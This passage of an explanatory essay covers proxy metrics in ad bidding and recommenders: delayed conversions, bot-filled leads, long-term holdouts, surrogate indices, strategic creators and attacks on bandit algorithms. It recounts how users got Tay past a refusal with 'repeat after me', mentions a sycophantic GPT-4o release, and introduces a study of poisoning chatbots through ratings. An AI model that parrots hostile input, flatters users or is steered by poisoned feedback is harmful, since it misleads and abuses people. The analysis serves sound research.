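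Bidders that adjust their spending to the current cost per conversion have a related problem. *Adapting Constrained Markov Decision Process for OCPC Bidding with Delayed Conversions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to existing methods that overlook the delay between clicks and conversions. Suppose the target is $50 per conversion, and the bidder spends $1,000 on 1,000 clicks. Twenty will convert, 6 on the same day and 14 on the next, so the true cost meets the target. That evening, however, the cost appears to be $167, so the bidder buys half as many clicks the next day, at the same price and the same true cost per conversion. These bring 3 conversions that day, and the 14 late ones also arrive, so the cost appears to be $29 and the bidder increases its spending again.

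Chapelle's solution was to model the delay alongside the conversion rate. Let p be the probability that a click ever converts. For clicks that do, the model assumes an exponential delay with rate λ (lambda), so the chance that a future buyer still hasn't bought after time t is e^(−λt). Both p and λ depend on features such as the ad and the person. A click that converts after a delay d contributes p × λe^(−λd) to the likelihood, the quantity that training maximises. A click that hasn't converted after time t contributes

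(1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will but haven't yet. From the same quantities, the probability that a click without a conversion will still lead to one is

p × e^(−λt) / [(1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)]

For the travel agent, this probability starts at 4%, is still 3.3% after one day, and falls to 0.2% after fifteen days. The model therefore treats one day without a booking as weak evidence that none will follow. After training, the bidder uses p and discards the delay model.

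The exponential curve is convenient but often wrong. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and colleagues at Google found that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and can change over time. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) assumes no particular curve and estimates the pattern of delays from the data.

Twitter had the same difficulty on a shorter timescale, because people clicked on some video ads an hour or a day after they appeared. Delaying model updates to wait for those clicks could badly hurt performance, even if the delay was only five minutes. The system therefore recorded every impression as a negative immediately and added a positive record if a click came later. Even after all the clicks arrive, N impressions with k clicks produce N negatives and k positives, so the apparent click rate is k / (N + k) instead of k / N. The odds, positives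 divided by negatives, give the correct rate. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) compared five ways of training on such data.

In live tests, the best corrections raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% over the uncorrected method. But revenue is an imperfect test, because higher predictions tend to raise bids even when the predictions are inaccurate. Chapelle's method did best on a public dataset with a simple linear model, but all the newer corrections beat it on Twitter's data with a neural network.

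More recent systems try to learn from late conversions without waiting for them. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe one at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that updates every hour. It uses the relation

short-window conversion rate = long-window conversion rate × share of those conversions that arrive within the short window

If 1% of clicks convert within an hour, and a quarter of all conversions come that quickly, the long-window conversion rate is 4%. If customers then start taking longer, so that only a fifth of conversions come within the hour, the one-hour rate falls to 0.8%. Dividing by the old figure of a quarter gives 3.2%, although the true rate is still 4%. Early data alone can't distinguish this delay from a real drop in the conversion rate.

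The system therefore keeps learning about delays from conversions as they arrive, but these are also a biased sample. If a shop had ten times its usual traffic yesterday, many of today's conversions will come from yesterday's clicks, and a one-day delay will look more typical than it is. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each delay by the number of conversions they expected from the clicks of that period. In an A/B test, the system raised conversions by 2.1% and the platform's revenue by 1.9%. That is good evidence of better prediction, but a rise in conversions credited to ads isn't a measure of how many the ads caused.

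According to its 2021 guide, Google takes the simpler step of giving less weight to recent clicks when an advertiser's customers are slow to buy. This prevents unnecessary bid cuts but presumably also slows the response to real problems. When a travel agent's payment page breaks, for example, the data look much the same as when customers are still deciding.

### Cheap and fake conversions

A bidder with a target cost per conversion also tends to favour conversions that are easy to get. If an advertiser counts a newsletter sign-up and a purchase as one conversion each, the bidder can meet its target more easily by buying ads that lead to sign-ups. Enquiry forms filled in by bots are even easier to get, and they count as successes unless someone removes them from the data.

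Suppose a building firm will pay $20 per enquiry and advertises on two websites, each of which supplies 1,000 clicks. The first site produces 30 real enquiries. The second produces 10 real ones and 50 from bots. Multiplying $20 by the share of clicks that produce a recorded enquiry gives bids of $0.60 per click on the first site and $1.20 on the second. If the firm pays what it bids, two-thirds of its money goes to the site that supplies a quarter of its real enquiries. In its reports, both sites cost $20 per enquiry, but a real enquiry from the second site costs $120.

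Retraining makes this worse. The higher bid wins more auctions on the second site, which brings more bot-filled forms, and these support the high bid in the next update. This can happen without anyone intending it. A site owner may use bots only to earn money from clicks, but the forms the bots fill in also raise the bidder's estimate of how valuable the site's visitors are. Outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens on a large platform. Neither Google's 2021 guide nor its 2026 help page on Smart Bidding discusses fake conversions, and the company may filter out many of them before training.

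The usual remedy is to train on a later outcome that is harder to fake. The building firm could report only *qualified leads*, which are enquiries that its sales staff consider genuine after speaking to the person who sent them. The bots' 50 forms would then no longer count, and the system would bid more for the first site.

Counting only qualified leads gives the bidder less data. If the firm receives 60 enquiries a month and 6 of them qualify, it will need five months to reach the 30 conversions that Google recommends as a minimum for judging results. Each qualified lead also takes longer to arrive than the form did, which brings back the problem of delayed feedback. Advertisers can instead assign each enquiry a value based on how often similar enquiries have led to sales. The bidder can then learn from each enquiry immediately, but bots that resemble good customers will get high values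 too. Even a qualified lead may be someone who would have called the firm without seeing an ad.

Customers may return even a completed purchase. *Display advertising* (2017) notes that Chapelle's model assumes a converted click can never become unconverted, which refunds violate. Suppose one product gets 50 orders from 1,000 clicks and customers return 20, while another gets 40 orders from the same number of clicks and customers return 4. A system trained on orders promotes the first product, although it keeps only 30 sales and the second keeps 36. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) proposes a continually updated model that predicts purchases and refunds separately and corrects for the delay in each. Without these corrections, a system underestimates sales because it counts recent clicks that may still lead to purchases as failures, and it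 overestimates satisfied buyers because it counts recent purchases that may still be refunded as final.

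## Detecting a failing proxy with experiments and surveys, since 2012

Engineers can train on refunds once they appear in a shop's records, but much of the harm from a bad proxy is never recorded so clearly. People who tire of exaggerated headlines or pages crowded with ads click and return slightly less often, and the logs don't link this to a change the operator made months earlier. To find the link, operators compare people who have had the change for some time with similar people who haven't had it, or they ask users directly.

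### Holdouts

A *holdout* is a random group of users whom an operator keeps on an old version, or without a feature, for months. It works like an advertiser's lift test but runs longer and can cover a whole product. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a group that sees none of the changes, to measure their combined effect. This is useful because a hundred changes that each look harmless in a two-week test might together drive people away.

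Long experiments are unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed the problem. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. The paper reports that at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. A long test withholds an improvement from some users, keeps users out of other teams' tests, and requires engineers to maintain two versions of the product.

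### How Google measured ad blindness

If Google shows more ads with its search results, it earns more that week, but people may learn to ignore ads. Google's researchers call this *ads blindness* and its opposite *ads sightedness*. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how they measured both.

A hypothetical search engine normally shows two ads with each search and tests showing three. The third ad is less relevant, so clicks per ad fall immediately. Over the next three months, people also learn to ignore ads, which lowers clicks per ad by another fifth.

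| | Ads per search | Clicks per ad shown | Clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two ads | 2 | 4.0% | 80 |
| Three ads, first day | 3 | 3.2% | 96 |
| Three ads, after three months | 3 | 2.56% | 77 |
| Back to two ads, after three months of three | 2 | 3.2% | 64 |

At $1 a click, a short test shows revenue up by 20%. After three months, revenue is 4% below where it started.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that they basically couldn't measure how users learn to ignore ads by running an A/B test for three months and watching the gap between the groups change. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, and the immediate one shifts with the season and with other updates to the system. If clicks on the third ad drop in January, the cause might be that users have learned to ignore it or that Christmas shopping has ended.

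Google measures what users learned during a test by putting both groups back on the old version when it ends, for a *post-period*. Suppose one group spent three months with three ads while the other always had two. If the first group now produces 64 clicks per 1,000 searches and the second produces 80, the 20% difference must come from what the first group learned, because both groups now see two ads.

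A post-period gives results only after the test ends, so Google added a second comparison that runs during the test. Each day it picks a new random set of browsers, tracked by their cookies, and shows them the new version for that day only. The people using these browsers have spent almost all their time with the old version. On the last day of the example, they click 96 times per 1,000 searches, while the long-exposed group clicks 77 times. The difference is again 20%, and Google can calculate it on any day of the test.

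The team followed ten changes to ad load and ranking in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly the same kind of curve:

learned change after time t = final change × (1 − e^(−βt))

Here β sets the speed of learning, and one value fitted all ten reasonably well. If half of the change happened in the first month, a two-week test would capture 28% of it and a three-month test 88%.

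Turning changed habits into a forecast of revenue requires a model of where the revenue comes from. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, use one that they call analogous to Google's:

revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × cost per click

Showing more ads raises the second factor immediately. Over the following months, ad blindness lowers the third, clicks per ad. Frustrated users may also visit less, which lowers the first factor, and advertisers who get less for their money may drop out, which lowers the fourth. If sessions and prices hold steady, the long-run effect is the short-run effect multiplied by the change in clicks per ad caused by user learning. In the example, this is 1.20 × 0.80 = 0.96.

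Google couldn't wait three months to judge every change, so the team built a model that uses measurements from a short test to predict the part of a change's effect that comes from users learning. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes ad blindness to the quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages the ads led to. The model had very few data points because each one required a study of about three months, and the team found the effects of changes to the page's appearance much harder to predict.

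Because of these findings, Google changed its ad-ranking auction formula in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, and over two years it cut the number of ads on phones by about half. Google reported that both users and the business benefited. But the outcome measured was still ad clicks and the revenue they bring. The method could show that short-term revenue was a poor guide to long-term revenue, but it would have missed any harm to users that didn't reduce revenue.

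LinkedIn got a different result when it repeated the design on its feed, with about a million members in each long-exposed group. More ads made people less likely to click on each one, but over three months the learned effect was much smaller than the immediate effect, and revenue stayed higher. Yan and colleagues note that most of the learned effects were still growing at the end of the three months, so the result is weak evidence that more ads increased revenue there in the long run.

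### Predicting the long run from the short run

It is hard to train or test a system directly on a long-run outcome such as whether people come back. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* that return visits are sparse and only weakly connected with any single recommendation.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed a way round this called the *surrogate index*, for problems such as judging the long-term effects of job training. It combines several short-run measures into one prediction of the long-run outcome. Let S stand for the short-run measures, such as a user's clicks and visits in the first week, X for what the operator knew about the user beforehand, and Y for the outcome, such as whether the user is still active after six months. The analyst takes old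 records in which Y is already known and fits

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average outcome among past users with those measures and characteristics. In a new test, the analyst calculates the index for everyone and compares the two arms:

estimated long-run effect = average index in the treatment arm − average index in the control arm

For this to be right, the change must affect the outcome only through the measures in S. Formally, Y must be independent of the person's arm, given S and X. Two people with the same background and the same first week must be equally likely to stay, whichever version they saw. The relation in the old records must also be causal and carry over to the new test.

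The first condition fails in this invented case. A news app divides its users into heavy readers, who open at least ten articles in their first week, and light readers. In its records, 70% of heavy readers and 40% of light readers are still active after six months. The app then tests headlines that oversell its articles.

| | Old headlines | Overselling headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Users who become heavy readers | 50% | 60% |
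| **Predicted to be active after six months** | **55%** | **58%** |
| Heavy readers who are actually still active | 70% | 60% |
| Light readers who are actually still active | 40% | 35% |
| **All users who are actually still active** | **55%** | **50%** |

The index predicts a gain of 3 percentage points, but the app loses 5. The extra clicks would add 3 points if clicks still meant what they used to. But the headlines also annoy people, which lowers the result by 8 points, and the number of articles they open doesn't reflect their annoyance.

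The change would easily pass the test. With 10,000 people in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the predicted gain is about 0.4 points. Waiting six months and counting who was left would have given a margin of 1.4 points. The prediction looks more precise because the index replaces each person's actual decision to stay or leave with an average. Participants in the 2026 workshop had often seen such narrow intervals. Sigerson and colleagues point out that these intervals don't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

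Adding more measures might correct this index. For example, the prediction for the treatment arm might fall if the app also counted articles that readers closed within ten seconds. But no list of measures is guaranteed to be complete, and the analyst can't check the assumption until the outcome is known.

The index can also mislead when a change annoys nobody. People with a lot of free time tend to open many articles and stay for months, so reading may not cause all of the gap between 70% and 40%. If the app splits each article into two pages that count separately, more people will pass the threshold of ten and the index will rise, but nobody will have a new reason to stay. Researchers used a 21-month experiment with audio ads at Pandora, a music service, to measure the true long-run effects and check estimates from ordinary records against them. Even with elaborate statistical controls,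 the estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

Product changes pose a further difficulty because a new ranking model, unlike a job training course, stays in place after the test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ordinary index misses any effect of continued exposure after the test. The paper's alternative predicts each period's measures from the previous period's, separately for each arm, until it reaches the date of interest. In two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this reduced bias by an average of about 60% compared with two simpler forecasts. The method still assumes that each period's measures capture everything relevant to the next period, so it too would miss annoyance that doesn't show up in the early data.

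### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

An analyst can compare past A/B tests instead of comparing people. If changes that raised a short-run measure also tended to improve the long-run outcome, the measure looks like a good proxy. Keen users, who both click more and stay longer, don't distort this comparison because random assignment spreads them evenly across the arms of each test.

Random assignment balances the arms of a test only on average. In any one test, chance will put a few more keen users in one arm, and that arm will have both more clicks and more return visits. Across many tests, these chance differences make the estimated effects on clicks and return visits correlated, even if none of the tested changes did anything. An analyst can check this by randomly reassigning the users of old tests to arms, which removes any real effect, and finding that the two estimates are still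 strongly correlated.

In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) use 1,500 simulated tests to show how much correlated noise can inflate the apparent correlation between a proxy and an outcome. The true effects on proxy and outcome each have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of only 0.2, while the noise has a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The observed covariance is 0.016, the sum of 0.002 from the true effects and 0.014 from the noise. Dividing it by the total variance of 0.03 gives an apparent correlation of 0.53, more than two and a half times the true one. The researchers exaggerated the simulation on purpose, but many of their real proxies had a noise correlation with the outcome of about 0.6.

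An analyst can estimate the noise in each test from the variation between its users and then subtract it. Here, subtracting 0.014 from 0.016 leaves the true covariance of 0.002. A simpler method is to split the users of each test into two random halves and compare the proxy in one half with the outcome in the other. This works because the halves share the same true effects but have different noise from random assignment.

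Even a well-aligned proxy is useless in a test too small to measure it. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its *measured* effect and the *true* effect on the outcome:

proxy quality = correlation between true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Suppose one proxy has a true correlation of 0.9 with the outcome and a noise variance eight times its signal variance, while another has a correlation of 0.5 and equal noise and signal variances. Their qualities are 0.9 / 3 = 0.30 and 0.5 / 1.41 = 0.35, so the second proxy is better despite its lower correlation. In a test with ten times as many users, the noise variance falls to a tenth and the qualities become 0.67 and 0.48, so the first proxy is better.

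In 307 tests of a real recommendation system, a weighted mix of three proxies reached a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. Under the researchers' assumptions, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy and the outcome move in the same direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 60% figure understates how useful the proxy is for big changes, because many of the tests had effects close to zero, where the direction hardly matters. Even so, the proxy is far from a reliable substitute for the goal.

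Sometimes the operator can measure the preferred outcome during the test, but only roughly. Companies often call this outcome the *north star*. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes to decide on a weighted average:

blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the north star

The weight on the proxy should fall as tests get larger, because the north star metric becomes easier to measure. In one programme at Netflix, the north star was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the versions tested had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays. At the median test size of about five million people per arm, the best blend gave clicks a weight of 52%. Below about two million per arm, all the weight went to clicks, and at 25 million, about 90% went to plays.

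Chou's simulations also show that an operator that trusts the proxy alone has a higher rate of false approvals when its tests are larger. Some changes that do nothing for the north star still raise the proxy, and a larger test is more likely to detect that increase. In Chou's model, half of these useless changes raise the proxy, so the rate of false approvals would approach one half in a big enough test. More data corrects for noise in a proxy, but it makes a misaligned proxy more dangerous, as it did with the two headlines.

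### How often the short run misleads

Participants in the 2026 workshop largely agreed that changes that look good in the short run seldom prove harmful later. A review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that 95% would have led to the same launch decision at two weeks as at two months. Kohavi and colleagues could not find one experiment at Microsoft where a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Many participants had found it hard to improve on the simplest forecast, which uses the short-run effect on a measure to predict the long-run effect on the same measure.

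This is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but the evidence has gaps. Two months may be too short, since at Pandora the effect of ads after one year could be more than double the effect after two months. Teams also tend to stop tests that go very badly or very well, so the experiments that run long mostly have mild effects. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

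One group of known reversals involves changes to content quality. Facebook removed some of the quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, including those against clickbait and sites stuffed with ads. After a month, these people were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, a change that Goodrow later described as a success, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks and only later rose above its old level. When Facebook sent people fewer notifications, time spent fell at first but had increased within a year. In all three cases, a short test would have favored the option that led to less use in the long run.

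The other groups were games that squeeze more money out of players until they leave, and some experiments with prices.

The experts disagreed on several practical questions. People often react strongly to a change just because it is new, so one platform discards the first few days of data, but some participants thought that novelty rarely altered a decision. Two organisations reported that surrogate indices built from ordinary records led to much the same launch decisions as the true outcomes, but many participants doubted the assumptions behind these indices. They mostly preferred to learn how an index relates to the true outcome from long experiments. An index with ten components needs at least ten such experiments, and few companies have enough. Most participants also thought that an index learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, could mislead badly about another, such as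 ranking, though at least one believed that broader measures could apply to different kinds of change.

### Asking users

Holdouts can't detect harm that the long-run outcome doesn't reflect. For example, someone may use an app every day for a year and wish they didn't. Surveying users in both arms of a test provides a second signal, which is more likely to disagree with engagement than another measure of engagement would be.

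In 2022 researchers combined an experiment with a survey at Facebook, where a random 0.5% of users had seen no ads since 2013. They surveyed more than 53,000 users with and without ads, using choices with real incentives to measure how much they valued Facebook, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. This is some evidence that ads did these users little harm, but the survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed anyone the ads had driven away.

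*Non-response bias* occurs when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose an operator surveys 10,000 users of an old version, of whom 60% are satisfied, and 10,000 users of a new one, of whom 50% are. If 10% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users reply, the old version gets 600 replies from satisfied users and 200 from dissatisfied ones, or 75% satisfied. The new version gets 500 and 250, or 67%. Both figures are too high, but the old version still correctly ranks above the new one.

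Now suppose that 3,000 of the 5,000 people who dislike the new version stop using it before the survey appears. The remaining 2,000 send in 100 unhappy replies, so 500 of the 600 replies are happy, or 83%. Satisfaction seems to have risen from 75% to 83% when it really fell from 60% to 50%.

Operators can invite everyone who was assigned to the test, including those who have left, for example by email. They can also compare the number of replies, since a drop from 800 to 600 is itself a warning. Analysts can give more weight to people from groups that seldom reply, dividing by the probability of a response as the search engineers divided by the probability of a look. This works for differences the operator has recorded, such as age or past activity, but fails if whether people reply depends on their mood.

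Surveys also need many replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 74%, an operator would need about 30,000 replies in each arm. At a response rate of 8%, that means inviting about 370,000 people per arm. Companies reduce this need by training a model on the replies they get to predict how other users would answer, as YouTube does with its star ratings. Once a recommender trains on those predictions, they become another proxy, and the survey that feeds them is no longer an independent check on the system.

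### When a learner chooses the changes

Methods for choosing a proxy from past tests depend on future tests resembling past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects in a new test come from the same distribution as before, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Chou makes the same assumption. It is reasonable when engineers propose changes for various reasons and use the proxy only to judge them. It is less reasonable when a learner is trained on the proxy, because the learner produces changes specifically to raise it.

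A participant in the 2026 workshop gave an example of how a proxy can fail. Past tests might show that changes which raise engagement on day 7 also raise it on day 60. A team that knows this could send everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer be a sign that people liked the product.

A proxy's past correlation with the goal can be high and still give no protection against gaming. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible changes to a ranking system, 995 have effects on clicks that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1%, and they move long-run visits in the same direction by half as much. The other five use a trick that raises clicks by 5% and lowers visits by 1%. Across all 1,000, clicks and visits have a correlation of 0.89 and move in opposite directions in only 0.5% of cases, so an analyst would consider clicks an excellent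 proxy.

An operator that launched every change that raised clicks would gain nearly 0.4% in visits per change on average. A learner that searched all 1,000 changes and kept the five best would pick the five harmful ones, because an ordinary change has almost no chance of raising clicks by 5%. The results differ because the learner selects much harder on the same proxy. The workshop's finding that reversals are rare is therefore weak evidence about a system that optimises directly for a short-run measure. It is based on the changes that companies happened to test for long enough, and the exceptions include clickbait, which a learner trained on clicks tends to find. Users' approval can mislead a test in the same way, as in 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that had done well in an A/B test.

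The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has published a count of how many harmful tricks are available to a real ranking system. An operator can look for them by running long experiments on the learner's own choices and using the results to re-estimate how the proxy relates to the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if a company can run only a few.

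Even a long experiment on an online learning system is hard to interpret, because the system keeps changing as it trains. If it updates daily, a three-month holdout compares the old version with about ninety successive new ones. Training a separate learner on each group's data makes the comparison cleaner, but each learner may then behave differently from one trained on everyone's data. Google's daily comparison solves part of the problem. The operator can show today's version to a few people from the holdout for one day and compare them with people who have used the learning system for months. Both groups see the same page, so any difference comes from the second group's earlier exposure to the system, though the comparison can't identify which of the ninety versions caused it.

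## Creators, fraudsters and coordinated users who feed the signal, since 2016

Most people in a holdout or a survey react to a page without caring what the system learns from them. Others care a great deal, and can try to change what an online learning system does by changing the feedback it receives. A publisher wants its headline in the top slot, a fraudster wants advertisers' money, and pranksters may want a company's chatbot to say something disgraceful.

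### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a 19-year-old American. The company suspended the account about 16 hours later, after more than 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust. The evidence that Tay learned hatred from its users is weaker than people often assume.

Users could type "repeat after me" and Microsoft's chatbot Tay would post whatever came next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who asked Tay for an antisemitic remark, failed to get one, and then used "repeat after me". Tay could also circle a face in a photo and add a caption, and people sent it pictures of Hitler. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft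 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

The claim that these exchanges changed how Tay answered other people is conjecture. BuzzFeed News states that Tay absorbed the abuse as part of its learning, but the examples mostly show copying. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, argues that copying is the whole explanation, and quotes The Verge's finding that many of the worst tweets simply repeated users' words. A few tweets don't fit this explanation. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up, without being told to repeat anything. That reply might have come from learning during the day, or from text that Tay had stored or trained on before launch. Microsoft's first statement, quoted in Fortune (2016), said "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" but didn't explain how that learning worked.

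If Tay was only copying users, Microsoft could have fixed most of the problem by removing one function. If it was learning from them, it would also have begun to abuse people who had never provoked it, and Microsoft would have had to restore an earlier version. Tay is good evidence that hostile users can find a weakness within hours, but poor evidence about training on feedback. Microsoft had learned little about hostile users from releasing similar bots in China and Japan, where users were cooperative and there was no comparable trouble.

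### Creators who adapt to the ranking

Most people who try to influence a ranking are not hostile. They make articles and videos, and they adapt to whatever gets shown. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game. Each creator makes one item, say an article, and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of trickery, g, such as exaggeration in the headline. In a simple version of the model,

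engagement = q + g

benefit to the reader = a + q − g/t

cost to the creator = q + k × g

Here a is the value a reader gets from an article made with no effort, t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and k is less than 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends the article. The platform excludes any article that would make the reader worse off, since the reader wouldn't open it, and recommends the remaining article with the highest engagement score.

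A creator who wants a higher score starts by adding tricks, because they take little effort. Once the reader is about to leave, the creator has to add some quality with each further trick. The table shows what happens with two creators when a and t are both 1, assuming they have reached an equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

| How the platform chooses | Average quality | Average trickery | Average benefit to the reader |
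|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free (k = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks half the price of quality (k = 0.5) | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

When exaggerating a headline takes no effort, creators competing for engagement put as much work into their articles as they would if the platform ranked by quality. But readers tolerate more exaggeration when the article is better, so creators exaggerate until readers gain nothing from reading. If the platform recommends articles at random, creators have no reason to improve their articles or exaggerate their headlines. Readers then get mediocre articles with honest headlines, and are better off than under engagement ranking.

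Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all readers have the same tolerance and an effortless article has some value to them. If an effortless article has no value, readers get no benefit from either engagement ranking or random choice. With two types of reader, engagement ranking beats random choice in some of the cases the researchers construct and does worse in others.

The second row of the table illustrates a stranger result, that average quality falls as tricks take more effort. Creators still need the tricks to compete, so they put effort into them that would otherwise have gone into the articles. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators need less effort to game them. I would be cautious about that advice if the aim is to help readers, since readers in the table are slightly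 better off when tricks take some effort than when they take none, even though the articles are worse.

Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can happen when readers' tolerance for tricks varies widely, because each creator then aims at one kind of reader, competes for a small audience and invests little in quality. Platforms can't observe quality directly, but they could estimate it from occasional user ratings.

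The model also predicts that the best articles will have the most exaggerated headlines, because a good article can keep a reader despite more exaggeration. To test this, the researchers used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users judged tweets from their own feeds. Angrier tweets had slightly more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in personalised feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is weak support, because the test uses anger as a proxy for exaggeration and favourites as a proxy for quality, and anger may itself attract favourites.

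Two of the model's assumptions probably push its conclusions in opposite directions. In the model, readers know before opening an article whether it is worth their time. But 70% of the people who clicked on headline A were dissatisfied, so real readers can end up worse off than if they had read nothing. Also in the model, each creator makes only one article and has no reputation to protect, whereas a publisher that wants readers to come back has a reason to exaggerate less.

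### When slow learning discourages effort

*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies creators who publish repeatedly on a platform that is still learning about them. Quality collapses even though the platform has a perfect proxy, because it learns from the actual benefit to readers.

The platform uses a version of a standard algorithm called Hedge, which recommends creators more often if their past work was good. The learning rate, r, sets how strongly past quality affects recommendations. Suppose a creator can make one item of quality p at a cost of p², and a recommendation is worth 1. The item raises the creator's chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most r × p. If the creator values income in the next round at a fraction d of income now, all the later rounds together are worth at most d / (1 − d). The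 effort can pay for itself only if

p² ≤ r × p × d / (1 − d)

which simplifies to

p ≤ r × d / (1 − d)

When d is 0.9, quality can't exceed 9r. Algorithms of this kind often reduce r in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, which helps keep regret low. If r is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, quality is at most 0.09. After a million rounds, r is 0.001 and the limit is 0.009, because creators stop trying when the platform barely responds to them.

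In this model, a daily reset of the learning rate, like the one at MSN, would give creators a reason to keep working. But Hu and colleagues note that when the learning rate is high, the game may lack a simple equilibrium, which makes creators' behaviour hard to predict. A high learning rate also makes the system respond more strongly to fake feedback.

The paper proposes instead that the platform stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a set standard. With ten creators and d at 0.9, the platform can sustain a quality of almost 0.3 in every round except the last. If it sets the standard much higher, creators will prefer to publish something worthless and accept the ban. A more elaborate version sets a different standard for each creator, so that they specialise in different audiences instead of all competing for the same one.

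The simpler rule requires the platform to see the quality of every item, including those it didn't recommend. A real platform has only noisy feedback on the items it showed, so permanent bans would eventually remove good creators after a week of poor feedback.

*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Buening et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to misleading descriptions. In its model, the strategic click-bandit, creators choose their own click rates, and the learner's design discourages them from misleading people to get more clicks. For example, a platform could measure satisfaction after the click and stop showing articles that drew more clicks than their satisfaction ratings justified. The publisher of headline A would then do better with a more modest headline.

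### How much tampering a bandit can withstand

Fraudsters can fake the feedback directly, as bots do when they fill in advertisers' enquiry forms. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) proves that an attacker who can alter the rewards can make standard bandit algorithms choose a particular option almost every time. The total alteration needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it roughly doubles between ten thousand rounds and a hundred million. Bandit algorithms explore less over time to avoid losing reward, so their low estimates for the other options rest on relatively few observations.

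*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can mislead any bandit algorithm whose average regret falls to zero, including those that don't assume rewards follow a stable pattern. The total tampering grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Low regret is no protection because the algorithm calculates it from the altered rewards, which make the attacker's option look best.

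These theorems assume an attacker who can change rewards before they reach the learner. Most fraudsters can only add feedback of their own, so the theorems show a weakness in the algorithms more than how hard it would probably be to defraud a real website.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presents bandit algorithms whose losses grow with the total amount of tampering. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) explains that a small amount of tampering can make standard algorithms eliminate the best option and keep losing reward even if the tampering stops. A robust algorithm limits the lasting damage from a burst of 600 fake clicks, however many readers arrive afterwards.

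*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends this approach to ranked lists, where a user reads from the top and clicks the first appealing result. But such guarantees help little against continuous fraud. If 5% of clicks are always fake, C grows as fast as the traffic does, and the learner can't determine from the clicks alone which option people prefer.

### Shifting a language model with ratings

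Some companies also train chatbots on users' ratings, assuming that one person's votes will make little difference among so many. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLM Hypnosis* by simulating a hostile user who could only write prompts and rate the answers. They mixed this user's ratings with a larger number of ordinary ones and trained small open models on the combined set.

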